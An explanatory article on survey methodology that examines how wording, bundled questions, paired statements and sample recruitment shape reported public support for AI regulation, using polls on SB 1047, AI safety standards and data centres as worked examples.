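# How question design inflates or distorts measured public support for AI policy

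## How can the wording of a question change what a poll finds?

Wording effects are differences in poll results that come from how pollsters phrase a question and which answers they offer. They matter in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) because campaigners, companies and politicians quote polls as proof of what the public wants. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety before release. In 2024, one poll found 28 percent support for the bill and another found 80 percent.

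The lower figure comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), for which the polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online on August 9–12. The memo names no client. The question mentioned a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars on small startups and jobs leaving California, then asked whether respondents supported or opposed the bill. The higher figure comes from *Registered Voter Omnibus* (Economic Security Project Action, 2024), for which YouGov interviewed 1,136 registered voters nationwide on September 11–13. Economic Security Project Action is an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, as it noted in its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The YouGov respondents read about tests to stop AI from shutting down the power grid or helping to create biological weapons,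 then chose whether the governor should sign or reject the bill.

The difference between Californians and the whole country probably explains little of the gap, since David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey*, also from 2024, found 77 percent support for its own description of the proposal. This case is extreme, but Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the research on public attitudes to AI and warned that results in general depend heavily on question framing, sampling method and timing.

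### How people answer

Survey researchers broadly agree on how people answer a question carefully. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, describe four steps: the person interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines what comes to mind into a judgement, and translates that judgement into one of the available answers. In a poll this usually takes a few seconds.

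Suppose a poll asks whether the government should require safety tests for powerful AI. Respondents have to decide what "powerful" means and who would run the tests. They may recall a news story about chatbots, or crash tests for cars, or nothing at all, and their judgement depends on what they recall. They then have to choose from the answers offered, so "yes, if the tests don't take years" becomes "somewhat support". Wording can affect every one of these steps. For an unfamiliar bill, it probably has the most effect on what respondents recall, because the question contains nearly everything they know about the subject. Rosenblatt's respondents had fines and lost jobs fresh in mind when they answered, while YouGov's had blackouts and biological weapons.

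Many people also put less than full effort into answering, which Krosnick and Presser call satisficing, a word they take from Herbert Simon. In the weak form, a person goes through all four steps carelessly and settles for the first answer that seems good enough. In the strong form, the person skips memory and judgement altogether, looks in the wording for a hint of a reasonable answer and, if there is none, picks one arbitrarily. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard, the respondent has had little practice thinking about the topic, or the answer does not seem to matter much. Questions about AI regulation probably often meet all three conditions. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, regards satisficing as a useful addition to the older cognitive model, which had neglected motivation.

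### One policy in four formats

Take an invented policy, a law requiring companies to pass safety tests before they release powerful AI, and an invented public of 100 people:

- 25 would go further and halt the development of such systems.
- 30 want the tests and nothing stronger.
- 20 would rather have companies test voluntarily but would accept a law.
- 15 oppose any government role.
- 10 have never thought about it.

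The table shows four ways of asking these people about the policy. The last column is calculated from the invented public, assuming that the ten people without an opinion choose "not sure" whenever it is offered, and that eight of them agree when the only choices are to agree or disagree.

| Format | Question | Answers offered | In favour of required tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree | "Companies should have to pass safety tests before releasing powerful AI." | Agree; disagree | 83 |
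| Support/oppose | "Would you support or oppose a law requiring companies to pass safety tests before releasing powerful AI?" | Support; oppose; not sure | 75 |
| Paired statements | "Which is closer to your view?" | "The law should require safety tests for powerful AI"; "Companies should decide for themselves how to test powerful AI"; not sure | 55 |
| List of options | "What should the government do about powerful AI?" | Halt its development; require safety tests; encourage voluntary tests; nothing; not sure | 30 |

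Nobody in this public changes their mind between the rows. The agree/disagree version presents only one view, and some people will agree with almost any statement, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Across eight studies that Krosnick and Presser cite, an average of 14 percent more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view in a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick one of the options offered.

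A support/oppose question names both directions but leaves respondents to imagine what happens if the law fails. The 20 people who would prefer voluntary testing cannot say so, and they count as supporters. Paired statements, which force a choice between two written positions, can offer them that option, and those who choose it no longer count as supporters. How far support falls depends on the rival statement, which the pollster writes. If it read "Powerful AI does not need testing", those 20 would still choose the law, and the count would return to 75.

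The list takes away a different group, the 25 who want a halt, who have nothing against tests but now have an answer they like better. If the pollster had left "halt its development" off the list, most of them would presumably have chosen tests, and few would have written in a halt. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, notes that people generally choose from the options they see rather than volunteer an answer, even when the best answer is missing. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a similar effect when they asked about the most important problem facing the country. Many more people named crime and violence when it was on a printed list than when they answered in their own words. The order of the options also matters, since people reading a list on a screen lean towards the early options and people hearing it over the telephone lean towards the late ones.

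All four numbers could be accurate. In this public, 75 people would accept the law and 30 would make it their first choice, and a campaigner who reported that 83 percent "want" it would be describing neither group.

### People without an opinion

The ten people who had never thought about the policy create a separate problem, because such people often answer anyway. A nonattitude is an answer that someone with no prior opinion makes up on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, using a survey that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

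Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, sets out Converse's reasoning. Individual answers to the same policy question correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 over two years, where 1 would mean that people's answers lined up perfectly, yet the national totals hardly moved. Real changes of mind should add up over time and lower the correlation, but the four-year correlations were typically as high as the two-year ones. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest chose at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, and their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. This model fitted almost perfectly on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and came close on the other questions.

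Critics reanalyzed the same interviews. Christopher Achen concluded in 1975 that the fault lay mainly with the questions, and Robert Erikson in 1979 rejected a literal reading of the two-group model. Smith thought the evidence pointed to a continuum from no view, through loose and changeable views, to settled ones. The dispute matters less to someone reading a poll, because whether the respondents were guessing or the questions were bad, a single answer was a weak guide to what the same person would say next time.

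In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested for nonattitudes more directly by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The act did not exist, but 33 percent took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short notice about his work. Schuman and Presser got similar results, 26 to 31 percent, when they asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills.

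The answers were not all random. Many respondents supported the Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure bills, because they guessed from its name that it would curb inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010), a study of the British public, also rejected the idea that people answer by a "mental coin flip". It found that they worked out what the question probably meant and then answered based on party loyalties and current political arguments. People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a non-existent issue, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. A question about an "AI safety bill" could similarly collect answers from people who firmly believe safety is good but have no view on the bill itself.

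In Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 points. Krosnick and Presser advise against offering it because it also attracts people who have an opinion but would need some effort to retrieve it. Their best evidence is a study by Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg, who asked three questions about building nuclear power plants. On the question that offered "don't know", 15 percent chose it. On the two later questions, which didn't offer it, only 3 and 4 percent failed to give an opinion, and the answers helped predict how the same people voted in a referendum a few months later. But voters facing a referendum have heard the arguments, so the result may not carry over to a bill that most people first hear about in the poll question.

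Leaving out a "not sure" option made little difference to support in the YouGov poll on SB 1047. When respondents could say "not sure", 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. On the next question, which had no such option, 80 percent wanted the governor to sign the bill and 20 percent wanted him to reject it. Opposition rose by eight points and support by only two. The description of the bill, which everyone had read before either question, is more likely to have raised support.

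### What the margin of error leaves out

Sampling error is the chance difference between the people who happened to be in a poll and the whole population. Measurement error is the difference between the answer a person gives and the opinion the pollster wanted to record. The margin of error printed under a poll covers sampling error only. For a share p and a sample of n people, the usual formula is

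1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pollsters normally publish the margin of error for p = 0.5, where it is largest. For Bold Decision's 1,005 interviews, that is 3.09 points, the figure in Rosenblatt's memo. YouGov also multiplies by a term for weighting, which adjusts a sample to resemble the electorate, and gets 3.1 points for its 1,136 interviews. Neither calculation depends on the question, so each margin would be the same whatever the pollster had asked.

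The margin therefore describes how much the results would vary if the pollster repeated the survey many times with the same wording. About 19 polls in 20 would land within three points of the result from asking the whole population the same question. If the wording raises measured support by ten points, it does so in all 20. The notes to the YouGov poll exclude "non-sampling errors" from the margin, and the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2024) warned in its September survey of likely voters that question wording, question order and timing may also affect results.

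Elections give some idea of how much error a poll's published margin leaves out. G. Elliott Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23 percent missed by more than the theoretical margin, against an expected 5 percent, and he puts the real uncertainty at roughly double the published figure. Elections are also easier to poll than AI policy, because the ballot largely settles what the pollster should ask and the count later reveals the error, while polls on AI policy have neither.

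### Testing the words and choosing the people

Researchers have no true value of public support to check a poll against, so they compare one wording with another. In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster randomly assigns respondents in the same survey to different versions of a question. The groups then differ only by chance, so any gap in their answers beyond chance comes from the wording. YouGov did this in Britain when it revived a question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act, as Jonathan Jones described in the *Spectator*. One group was asked only whether the act should be repealed, a second also read that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, and a third read the same about Labour politicians. Overall, 18 percent offered an opinion on the act.

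Split-ballot experiments need large samples. With 500 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about six points, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. Unlike the two groups in a split-ballot experiment, the two SB 1047 polls differed in population, date, description and answer options all at once, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the 52-point gap.

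How pollsters recruit respondents is a separate matter from how they word questions. For a probability-based panel, a pollster recruits people at random from the population, in the United States usually by drawing home addresses and writing to them. The panel members then take surveys regularly, mostly online. An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of volunteers, who may have signed up through an advertisement or a website that pays small rewards. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading", since the formula assumes random selection. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers on public surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples and that the papers used the term inconsistently.

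The largest direct comparison is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples between June 14 and July 21, 2021, interviewing 29,937 American adults in all. It then checked the answers against 28 government benchmarks. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. However, the opt-in samples were more accurate on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three probability-based panels overstated by 8 or 9 points.

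Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8 percent of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the probability-based panels. Pew Research Center (2026) still describes such respondents as primarily a threat to opt-in polls. In questions about AI policy, "yes" or "agree" is often the answer in favour of regulation, so these respondents would add to the measured support. A probability-based panel removes most of them, but its results still depend on how the question is worded.

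## What does agreement mean when one question asks two things?

If a survey question contains two ideas, nobody knows which one people were answering, even if the sample represents the population perfectly. Survey researchers call a question double-barreled if it asks about two or more things but allows only one answer. Bundled questions are a broader class that creates the same problem by tying a policy to a reason, a condition, a cost or a second policy. Industry groups and advocates of regulation both use them in polls on AI policy.

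### Kinds of bundled question

The most familiar kind of two-part question joins two claims with "and". For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI and runs its own polls, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on June 10–11. It asked which of two goals for AI policy they prioritised more, and each goal had two parts. Seventy-one percent chose keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and preserving the country's strategic advantage. Seventeen percent chose freedom for developers to innovate and bringing the benefits of AI to the public. A person who wants the public to benefit but developers to have less freedom agrees with half of the second goal and has no good answer.

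Other questions supply a reason along with the policy. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, polled 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24, 2025, and announced that 69 percent considered a single national standard for AI development important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies". The 69 percent may include people who like start-ups but don't know whether a national standard would help them. The AI Policy Institute also included a reason when it asked about making developers adopt cybersecurity protections "in order to prevent foreign governments from obtaining access to proprietary AI technology", which 70 percent supported.

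A policy option that includes a condition can attract people who want quite different things. The June poll included an option labelled "Ban", under which it would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's. Companies could build them only after more research "to prove that these systems would be safe". This option is open both to people who never want such systems and to people who expect the research to take six months. Wording such as "even if it slows development" also bundles two questions, but it adds a drawback instead of a condition.

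Some survey questions combine several measures into one proposal. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents whether they would ban data centres from their community or allow them with AI "guardrails", which could cover extreme risks, safety, security, transparency and job protections such as retraining. Support for a ban was 38 percent, compared with 57 percent when the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI rules. The institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), attributed the difference to safety measures. The job protections may have mattered just as much, and the results cannot separate the two.

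### Two statements about control

In the same poll, the institute asked people to agree or disagree with statements about keeping AI under control. One began with the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it grows more powerful, followed by the sentence "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed." Eighty-four percent agreed, 7 percent disagreed and 10 percent were not sure.

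This question combines a claim about technology with a demand on Congress. Someone may think the danger is exaggerated and still want Congress to monitor it. Someone else may be very frightened but want an international body or the companies' own engineers to deal with it. Neither can answer accurately. The second sentence also depends on the first, because "this risk" refers to the serious risk that respondents have just read about.

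The demand that Congress address the risk is vague. It could mean a hearing, a research grant or a ban, and people who want any of these can agree. The web summary of the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) nevertheless gives only the half of the question about Congress. The full report gives both halves in the text but only the half about Congress in the chart label.

Simpler questions got lower figures. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 for its *AI Topline* (2026). When asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65 percent said too little. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. The comparison is loose,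 because the first question offered a middle answer and the second offered the states as an alternative, and someone content with current regulation could still want Congress to watch one particular risk. But people who are unsure which level of government should lead could easily agree with a statement that happens to mention Congress.

The other statement was that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans", with the condition "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Eighty-two percent agreed, 8 percent disagreed and 10 percent were not sure.

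People could agree with this statement for several incompatible reasons. Some may want such systems never to be built and believe that companies could never meet the condition. Others may want a law that stops development until a regulator is satisfied. Because the statement doesn't mention a law, people who dislike regulation but expect companies to act responsibly can agree too, as can people who think companies are already close to showing that they have control. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration. Disagreement is just as mixed, because an enthusiast who finds the condition too strict and an opponent who would object even after a successful demonstration would both have to disagree. The 82 percent agreement is good evidence that most people dislike the idea of building superhuman AI that nobody can control, but weak evidence that they support a legal moratorium.

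### Both halves or either half

Measured agreement with the loss-of-control statement depends heavily on how people respond when they accept only half of it. Suppose that of every 100 people, 80 accept claim A (the risk is serious), 60 accept claim B (Congress should act), and 55 accept both. Then 25 accept only A, 5 accept only B, and 15 accept neither.

| How people answer | Who agrees | Agreement |
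|---|---|---|
| They agree only if they accept both halves | 55 | 55 percent |
| They react to the part about Congress and ignore the rest | 55 + 5 | 60 percent |
| They react to the part about risk and ignore the rest | 55 + 25 | 80 percent |
| They agree if they accept either half | 55 + 25 + 5 | 85 percent |

Bundling can therefore lower measured support as well as raise it. In this population, 60 percent want Congress to act, but agreement with the statement could come out at 55 percent or 85 percent.

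Real respondents probably don't all follow one rule. If a share s of the people who accept only one half of the question say "agree" anyway, total agreement is 55 + 30s percent. When s is 0.5, that is 70 percent. A pollster who asks only the bundled question sees the total but cannot work out s.

It is even harder to work out from a published figure what people think of each half of a statement. If everyone who agreed with the institute's statement accepted both halves, at least 84 percent think the risk is serious and at least 84 percent want Congress to act. If accepting either half was enough, 84 percent accept at least one, and the figure alone doesn't rule out zero support for action by Congress. Support is surely well above zero, but the evidence for that has to come from other questions.

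Even accurate percentages for each half of a question don't show how many people accept both. If 80 percent accept the first half and 60 percent accept the second, the share accepting both could be anywhere from 40 percent (80 + 60 − 100) to 60 percent. To find the actual share, a pollster has to ask the same people about each half separately.

Pollsters could also ask a few people to explain their answers before the main survey. Researchers on AI rarely seem to do this. Of the 44 academic papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage.

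### Experiments on double-barreled items

The advice against double-barreled items is much older than the evidence for it. Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomised experiments comparing double-barreled items with versions that kept only one part. The versions differed in their average answers and in how those answers were statistically related to the attitude they were meant to measure. At least one of the single-part versions was more valid than the double-barreled one.

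Menold also timed the answers. People took no longer to answer the double-barreled items than the shorter ones, and were sometimes quicker, which is odd if they were weighing two things. She concluded that respondents may consider only one part of the question. If people did the same with the loss-of-control statement, measured agreement in the invented population would be near 60 or 80 percent, depending on which half they considered.

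A survey item with two sentences can cause the same problem as one with two clauses. Menold and Raykov (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity*, randomly assigned people to three groups and compared two-sentence items with one-sentence items. They found that the wording can affect criterion validity, which is how well answers match an outside measure they should predict. The statement about Congress and loss of control also has two sentences.

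Other work has found less harm from asking two things at once. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* describes an experiment in which 2,234 people in the United States and Britain answered a 60-item personality questionnaire in 2016. One group saw the original items, about half of which contain two descriptions. The other saw a version in which experts had simplified the language and cut every item to a single description. The simplified version was no more reliable and predicted health, income and life satisfaction no better. Its items also corresponded less clearly to the personality traits they were supposed to measure, perhaps because they had become vaguer. For example, "Can be cold and uncaring" became "Can be cold".

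People also tended to agree more with the simplified versions, doing so on 17 of the 25 items where average answers differed noticeably. The researchers attributed this to vagueness, but the same pattern would appear if some people agreed with the original only when both descriptions fitted them. "Cold" and "uncaring" are close in meaning, so a person who overlooks one of them gives much the same answer. A claim about the danger of AI and a demand on Congress differ much more, so the personality results are probably weak evidence about questions that combine them.

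Bundling may also hide how unsure people are. In *Capturing richer information*, a small study of survey methods, participants marked a range on a scale instead of a single point. They gave wider ranges for joint topics such as cooking and eating than for cooking or eating separately, while the midpoints hardly differed. A poll that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" would not record that difference in width.

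People can also choose a compound statement without accepting all of it. The creationist option in Gallup's long-running question about human origins is that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. Bishop, Thomas and Wood (2010), in *Measurement Error, Anomalies, and Complexities in Americans’ Beliefs about Human Evolution*, analysed a national Harris survey from August 2008 that included a modified version of this question and separate questions on related beliefs. Among people who chose the creationist option, 54 percent also thought that all living animals share common ancestors, and 56 percent believed that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago. Some of these beliefs are compatible, since dinosaurs could have died out long before a recent creation of humans, but Bishop and colleagues concluded that the question greatly overstates the number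 of orthodox creationists, which they put at 20 to 25 percent instead of Gallup's 45.

The most useful experiments on policies bundled with a purpose concern government spending. Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed split-ballot experiments from the 1984, 1985 and 1986 General Social Surveys, a long-running American study. Respondents said whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984, 17.9 percent of college-educated respondents thought it spent too little on "assistance to big cities", but 51.0 percent thought it spent too little on "solving the problems of big cities". The second wording assumes that the money would solve the problems. The gap was smaller among people who had not finished high school, 30.0 against 49.3 percent, so more education did not make respondents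 less sensitive to the wording.

Most of the added purposes had no such effect, however. For six issues, the researchers added only a positive verb before the topic. Two of those issues, big cities and spending on Black Americans, showed a significant difference in all three years. The phrase about start-ups in TechNet's poll may therefore have added 30 points or none. TechNet could have measured its effect by leaving it out for a random half of the sample.

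### When the package is the right question

A defender of bundled questions can reply that laws come in bundles. A member of Congress votes on a whole bill and cannot vote for section 2 and against section 5. Polls about the separate parts may not show what people think of the whole, either. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 American adults, which the polling firm conducted on its own account on June 18–19. It asked about each measure separately:

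- 89 percent supported making companies disclose safety-test results.
- 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.
- 80 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system.

By the same arithmetic, between 58 and 80 percent support all three measures. But someone who likes two of them and dislikes the third might still back a bill containing all three, or might dislike the third enough to oppose the bill. To find out how many people support the bill, a poll would have to ask about the bill itself.

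Asking about two things in one question is defensible when a real proposal combines them and the question describes it fully, including the parts people may dislike. The federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan combines national AI rules with limits on state laws. People who want both the national rules and the state laws have to decide which matters more, and separate questions would let them avoid that decision. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, published May polls of 866 likely voters in one congressional district and 637 in another. In its press release, the group condemned the bill for trading away state protections "for nothing in return". A pollster who described the bill that way would get a poor measure of support for the package, as would one who mentioned only the national rules.

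Asking about two things at once sometimes seems to make little difference. In late 2025, Congress considered adding a block on state AI laws to its annual defence bill. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports that 57 percent opposed the idea and 19 percent supported it in a YouGov poll for the institute, a think tank on marriage and family life. Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports an earlier YouGov survey of 763 people who voted in 2024, conducted on June 18. It asked about legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years", without mentioning the defence bill, and opponents again outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The polls differed in date and in other details of the proposal, so the defence bill may still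 have had some effect, but the similar results make it unlikely that most of the opposition came from dislike of that bill.

The defence does not apply to the statement about Congress and loss of control, because lawmakers would not be voting on how serious a risk is. It applies only weakly to the data-centre question, because the guardrails listed there were possibilities and not the text of a proposal. It also does not justify a campaigner presenting support for a package as support for one of its parts.

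Researchers can ask about a whole proposal and still learn how each part affects support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals whose features vary. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair and rated both. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, give control to governments or to technology companies, and work nationally or internationally.

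Since people saw many combinations, the researchers could average the results for all proposals that shared a feature. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other features. American respondents preferred government control but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. These are average effects for proposals with three features, so they don't predict how the public would respond to a particular bill with dozens of provisions. But they show which features people responded to, which a single question about a package cannot.

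### The loss-of-control statement as separate questions

A pollster could replace the institute's statement with three questions:

1. "How serious a risk, if any, is it that people will lose control of advanced AI systems?" (Very serious; fairly serious; not very serious; no risk; not sure.)
2. "Should Congress pass new laws on how companies develop advanced AI, or are new laws unnecessary?" (Pass new laws; new laws are unnecessary; not sure.)
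3. For people who want new laws: "What should those laws require?" (Answers in the respondent's own words.)

Splitting a question can also distort the answers. Pew Research Center used to ask about human evolution in two steps, first whether humans had evolved and then, for those who said yes, whether God had a role. It compared this with a single question that offered all the positions at once. In the two-step version, 31 percent said humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 18 percent in the single question, according to figures quoted in Hot Air's *How many creationists are there in America?* (2019). Some people who accepted evolution apparently rejected it in the first step because they could not yet mention God.

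The pollster should ask everyone the question about Congress, including people who see no risk, since they may want laws because of fraud or lost jobs. Half of them should answer it before the question about risk, in case the order matters. A separate random group could respond to the institute's original statement. Suppose the separate questions showed that 80 percent see a risk, 60 percent want new laws and 55 percent do both, while 85 percent agreed with the original statement. The original would then have shown 25 points more support for action by Congress than the separate question did. Combining the two questions could explain much of that gap, but some of it might come from the agree/disagree format and the vagueness of "addressed".

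## What does a choice between two statements show?

The AI Policy Institute's statements about controlling AI were not paired with alternatives, so people who disagreed never had to say what they would prefer. Paired statements give respondents a second position to choose, so a habit of agreeing no longer favours one side. People who like the sound of safety tests also have to compare them with something else.

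Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends a choice between two statements over agree/disagree, mainly because less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree with whatever statement they read. When Pew tried both formats on one of its regular values questions, the overall results and the pattern by education both differed greatly. Two Pew surveys give a rough idea of how large the difference might be. In 2007, 49 percent of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, according to Pew's *Say Military Strength Ensures Peace*. By 2019 Pew was pairing that claim with one about good diplomacy, and Pew's *Views of foreign policy* (2019) reports 26 percent for military strength and 73 percent for diplomacy. Some of the drop may be a real change of opinion over those twelve years.

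Pew also recommends "forced-choice" questions as more accurate, but it uses the term for a series of yes/no questions. Pew Research Center (2019) compared such a series with a list on which people tick everything that applies to them, in an experiment with 4,581 adults. People did not choose between two positions in either version, so the finding is not evidence that paired statements are more accurate.

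### Why the rival statement matters

Even a brief mention of the other side can lower support. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked whether there should be a law making people turn down their heating in a fuel shortage, and 38.3 percent said yes. When they added "or do you oppose such a law?", support was 29.4 percent. A split-ballot study, *Effects of Presenting One versus Two Sides of an Issue*, found that offering an alternative position also affects whether people give an opinion.

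Spelling out the opposing view in full seems to add little beyond mentioning it briefly. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) reports two experiments in national telephone polls in 2002. Some people were asked whether the government "is or is not" doing enough to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism, while others heard both positions as full clauses. In June, 67.4 percent of those who heard the short version and 66.5 percent of those who heard the full version said the government was doing enough. In December, the figures were 64.2 and 63.6 percent.

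Support for a statement can change when the alternative brings in a new idea. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether domestic policy or foreign policy should matter more to President Bush, and 52 percent chose domestic policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and only 33 percent chose domestic policy. A reader who saw only the two figures for domestic policy might have thought that the public had changed its mind, although that option was worded the same way in both versions.

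### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll centred on paired statements. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey respondents. The institute weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Its stated margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 under the usual formula for 1,007 people. The larger figure presumably allows for the weighting, and corresponds to the precision of a simple random sample of about 545 people.

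The institute also says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording and got similar results. That is some reassurance about the panels, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers.

Three questions asked "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" and offered two of the following approaches at a time, plus "not sure":

- No regulation. AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users.
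- Regulatory guardrails, which the institute's report calls mandatory standards. Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons and from evading human control.
- The temporary ban on building more powerful systems, described in the previous section.

Likely voters chose standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8, with 14 percent unsure. They chose standards over a ban by 66 to 21, with 13 percent unsure, and a ban over no regulation by 63 to 17, with 19 percent unsure. Support for a ban was therefore either 21 or 63 percent, depending on the alternative. Among Republicans, it was 18 percent against standards and 56 percent against no regulation.

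Those results are consistent with each other, so they don't have to mean that people answered carelessly. Suppose that 58 percent of voters put standards first, 21 percent the ban and 8 percent no regulation, and that 13 percent are unsure whichever options are offered. Suppose also that people who want a ban would rather have standards than nothing, and that people who want no regulation would rather have standards than a ban. When standards aren't offered, the 58 percent who prefer them have to pick their second choice, and the table divides them between the ban and no regulation to match the poll.

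| Group | Share | Standards or no regulation | Standards or ban | Ban or no regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards first, then ban | 42 | Standards | Standards | Ban |
| Standards first, then no regulation | 9 | Standards | Standards | No regulation |
| Standards first, unsure about the rest | 7 | Standards | Standards | Not sure |
| Ban first | 21 | Standards | Ban | Ban |
| No regulation first | 8 | No regulation | Standards | No regulation |
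| Unsure | 13 | Not sure | Not sure | Not sure |
| Total for this electorate | 100 | 79–8, 13 unsure | 66–21, 13 unsure | 63–17, 20 unsure |
| The institute's poll | | 78–8, 14 unsure | 66–21, 13 unsure | 63–17, 19 unsure |

Every figure is within a percentage point of the published one. Of the 63 percent who chose the ban over no regulation, two-thirds (42 percent of all respondents) would have preferred standards. The institute came to much the same conclusion from the raw results, reading the 63 percent as mainly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

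Other electorates would also fit these results, but they could not be very different. People who rank standards first should choose them in both pairings that include them. Since 78 percent chose standards in one pairing and 66 percent in the other, between 44 percent (78 + 66 − 100) and 66 percent must have chosen them in both. People who rank the ban first should choose it over standards, so they can make up at most about 21 percent. These limits assume that people have a settled order of preference and that the same people, or random groups of them, answered all three questions.

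A list question in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* gives a rough check. The survey of 1,000 adults on June 3–8, 2026, let people choose several policies. "Ban the use of AI" got 17.7 percent and "do nothing" got 8.7 percent, close to the 21 and 8 percent above. But banning all use of AI is far more drastic than pausing the development of more powerful systems, so the match may be partly luck.

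Standards appear to be the most popular of the institute's three approaches, since they beat each of the others. The pairings don't produce a single number for "support for a ban", and there may not be one. If Congress were choosing between a ban and nothing, 63 percent would be the more relevant figure. If it were also considering a bill with safety standards, 21 percent would be.

The descriptions also favour standards. The AI Policy Institute says it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", and some of its other questions mention red tape and slower innovation, but these three do not. The standards option lists bioweapons and loss of control as dangers it would address and mentions no drawbacks, while the no-regulation option includes no reason to support it. The no-regulation option also doesn't describe the present situation, because some states already regulate AI.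 Respondents had also read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and losing control of AI in several earlier questions. Pew's guide gives examples of earlier questions moving later answers by eight or ten points, but a shift of that size would not make a 78 to 8 result close.

### Data centres with and without guardrails

The institute used the same design to ask whether respondents' own communities should allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, allow them with guardrails on the AI systems inside, or ban them. Given a choice between a ban and data centres without AI-specific rules, respondents chose the ban by 57 percent to 21. When the alternative to a ban was data centres with guardrails, they chose the data centres by 47 to 38. Between the two kinds of data centre, they chose the one with guardrails by 73 to 6.

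These results would occur if 41 percent of voters wanted guardrails first, 38 percent wanted a ban, 6 percent wanted no rules and 15 percent were unsure. If the only options were a ban and an unregulated data centre, about 19 of those 41 percentage points would go to the ban and 15 to the data centre, with 7 undecided. On this reading, almost as many voters want no data centres as want regulated ones.

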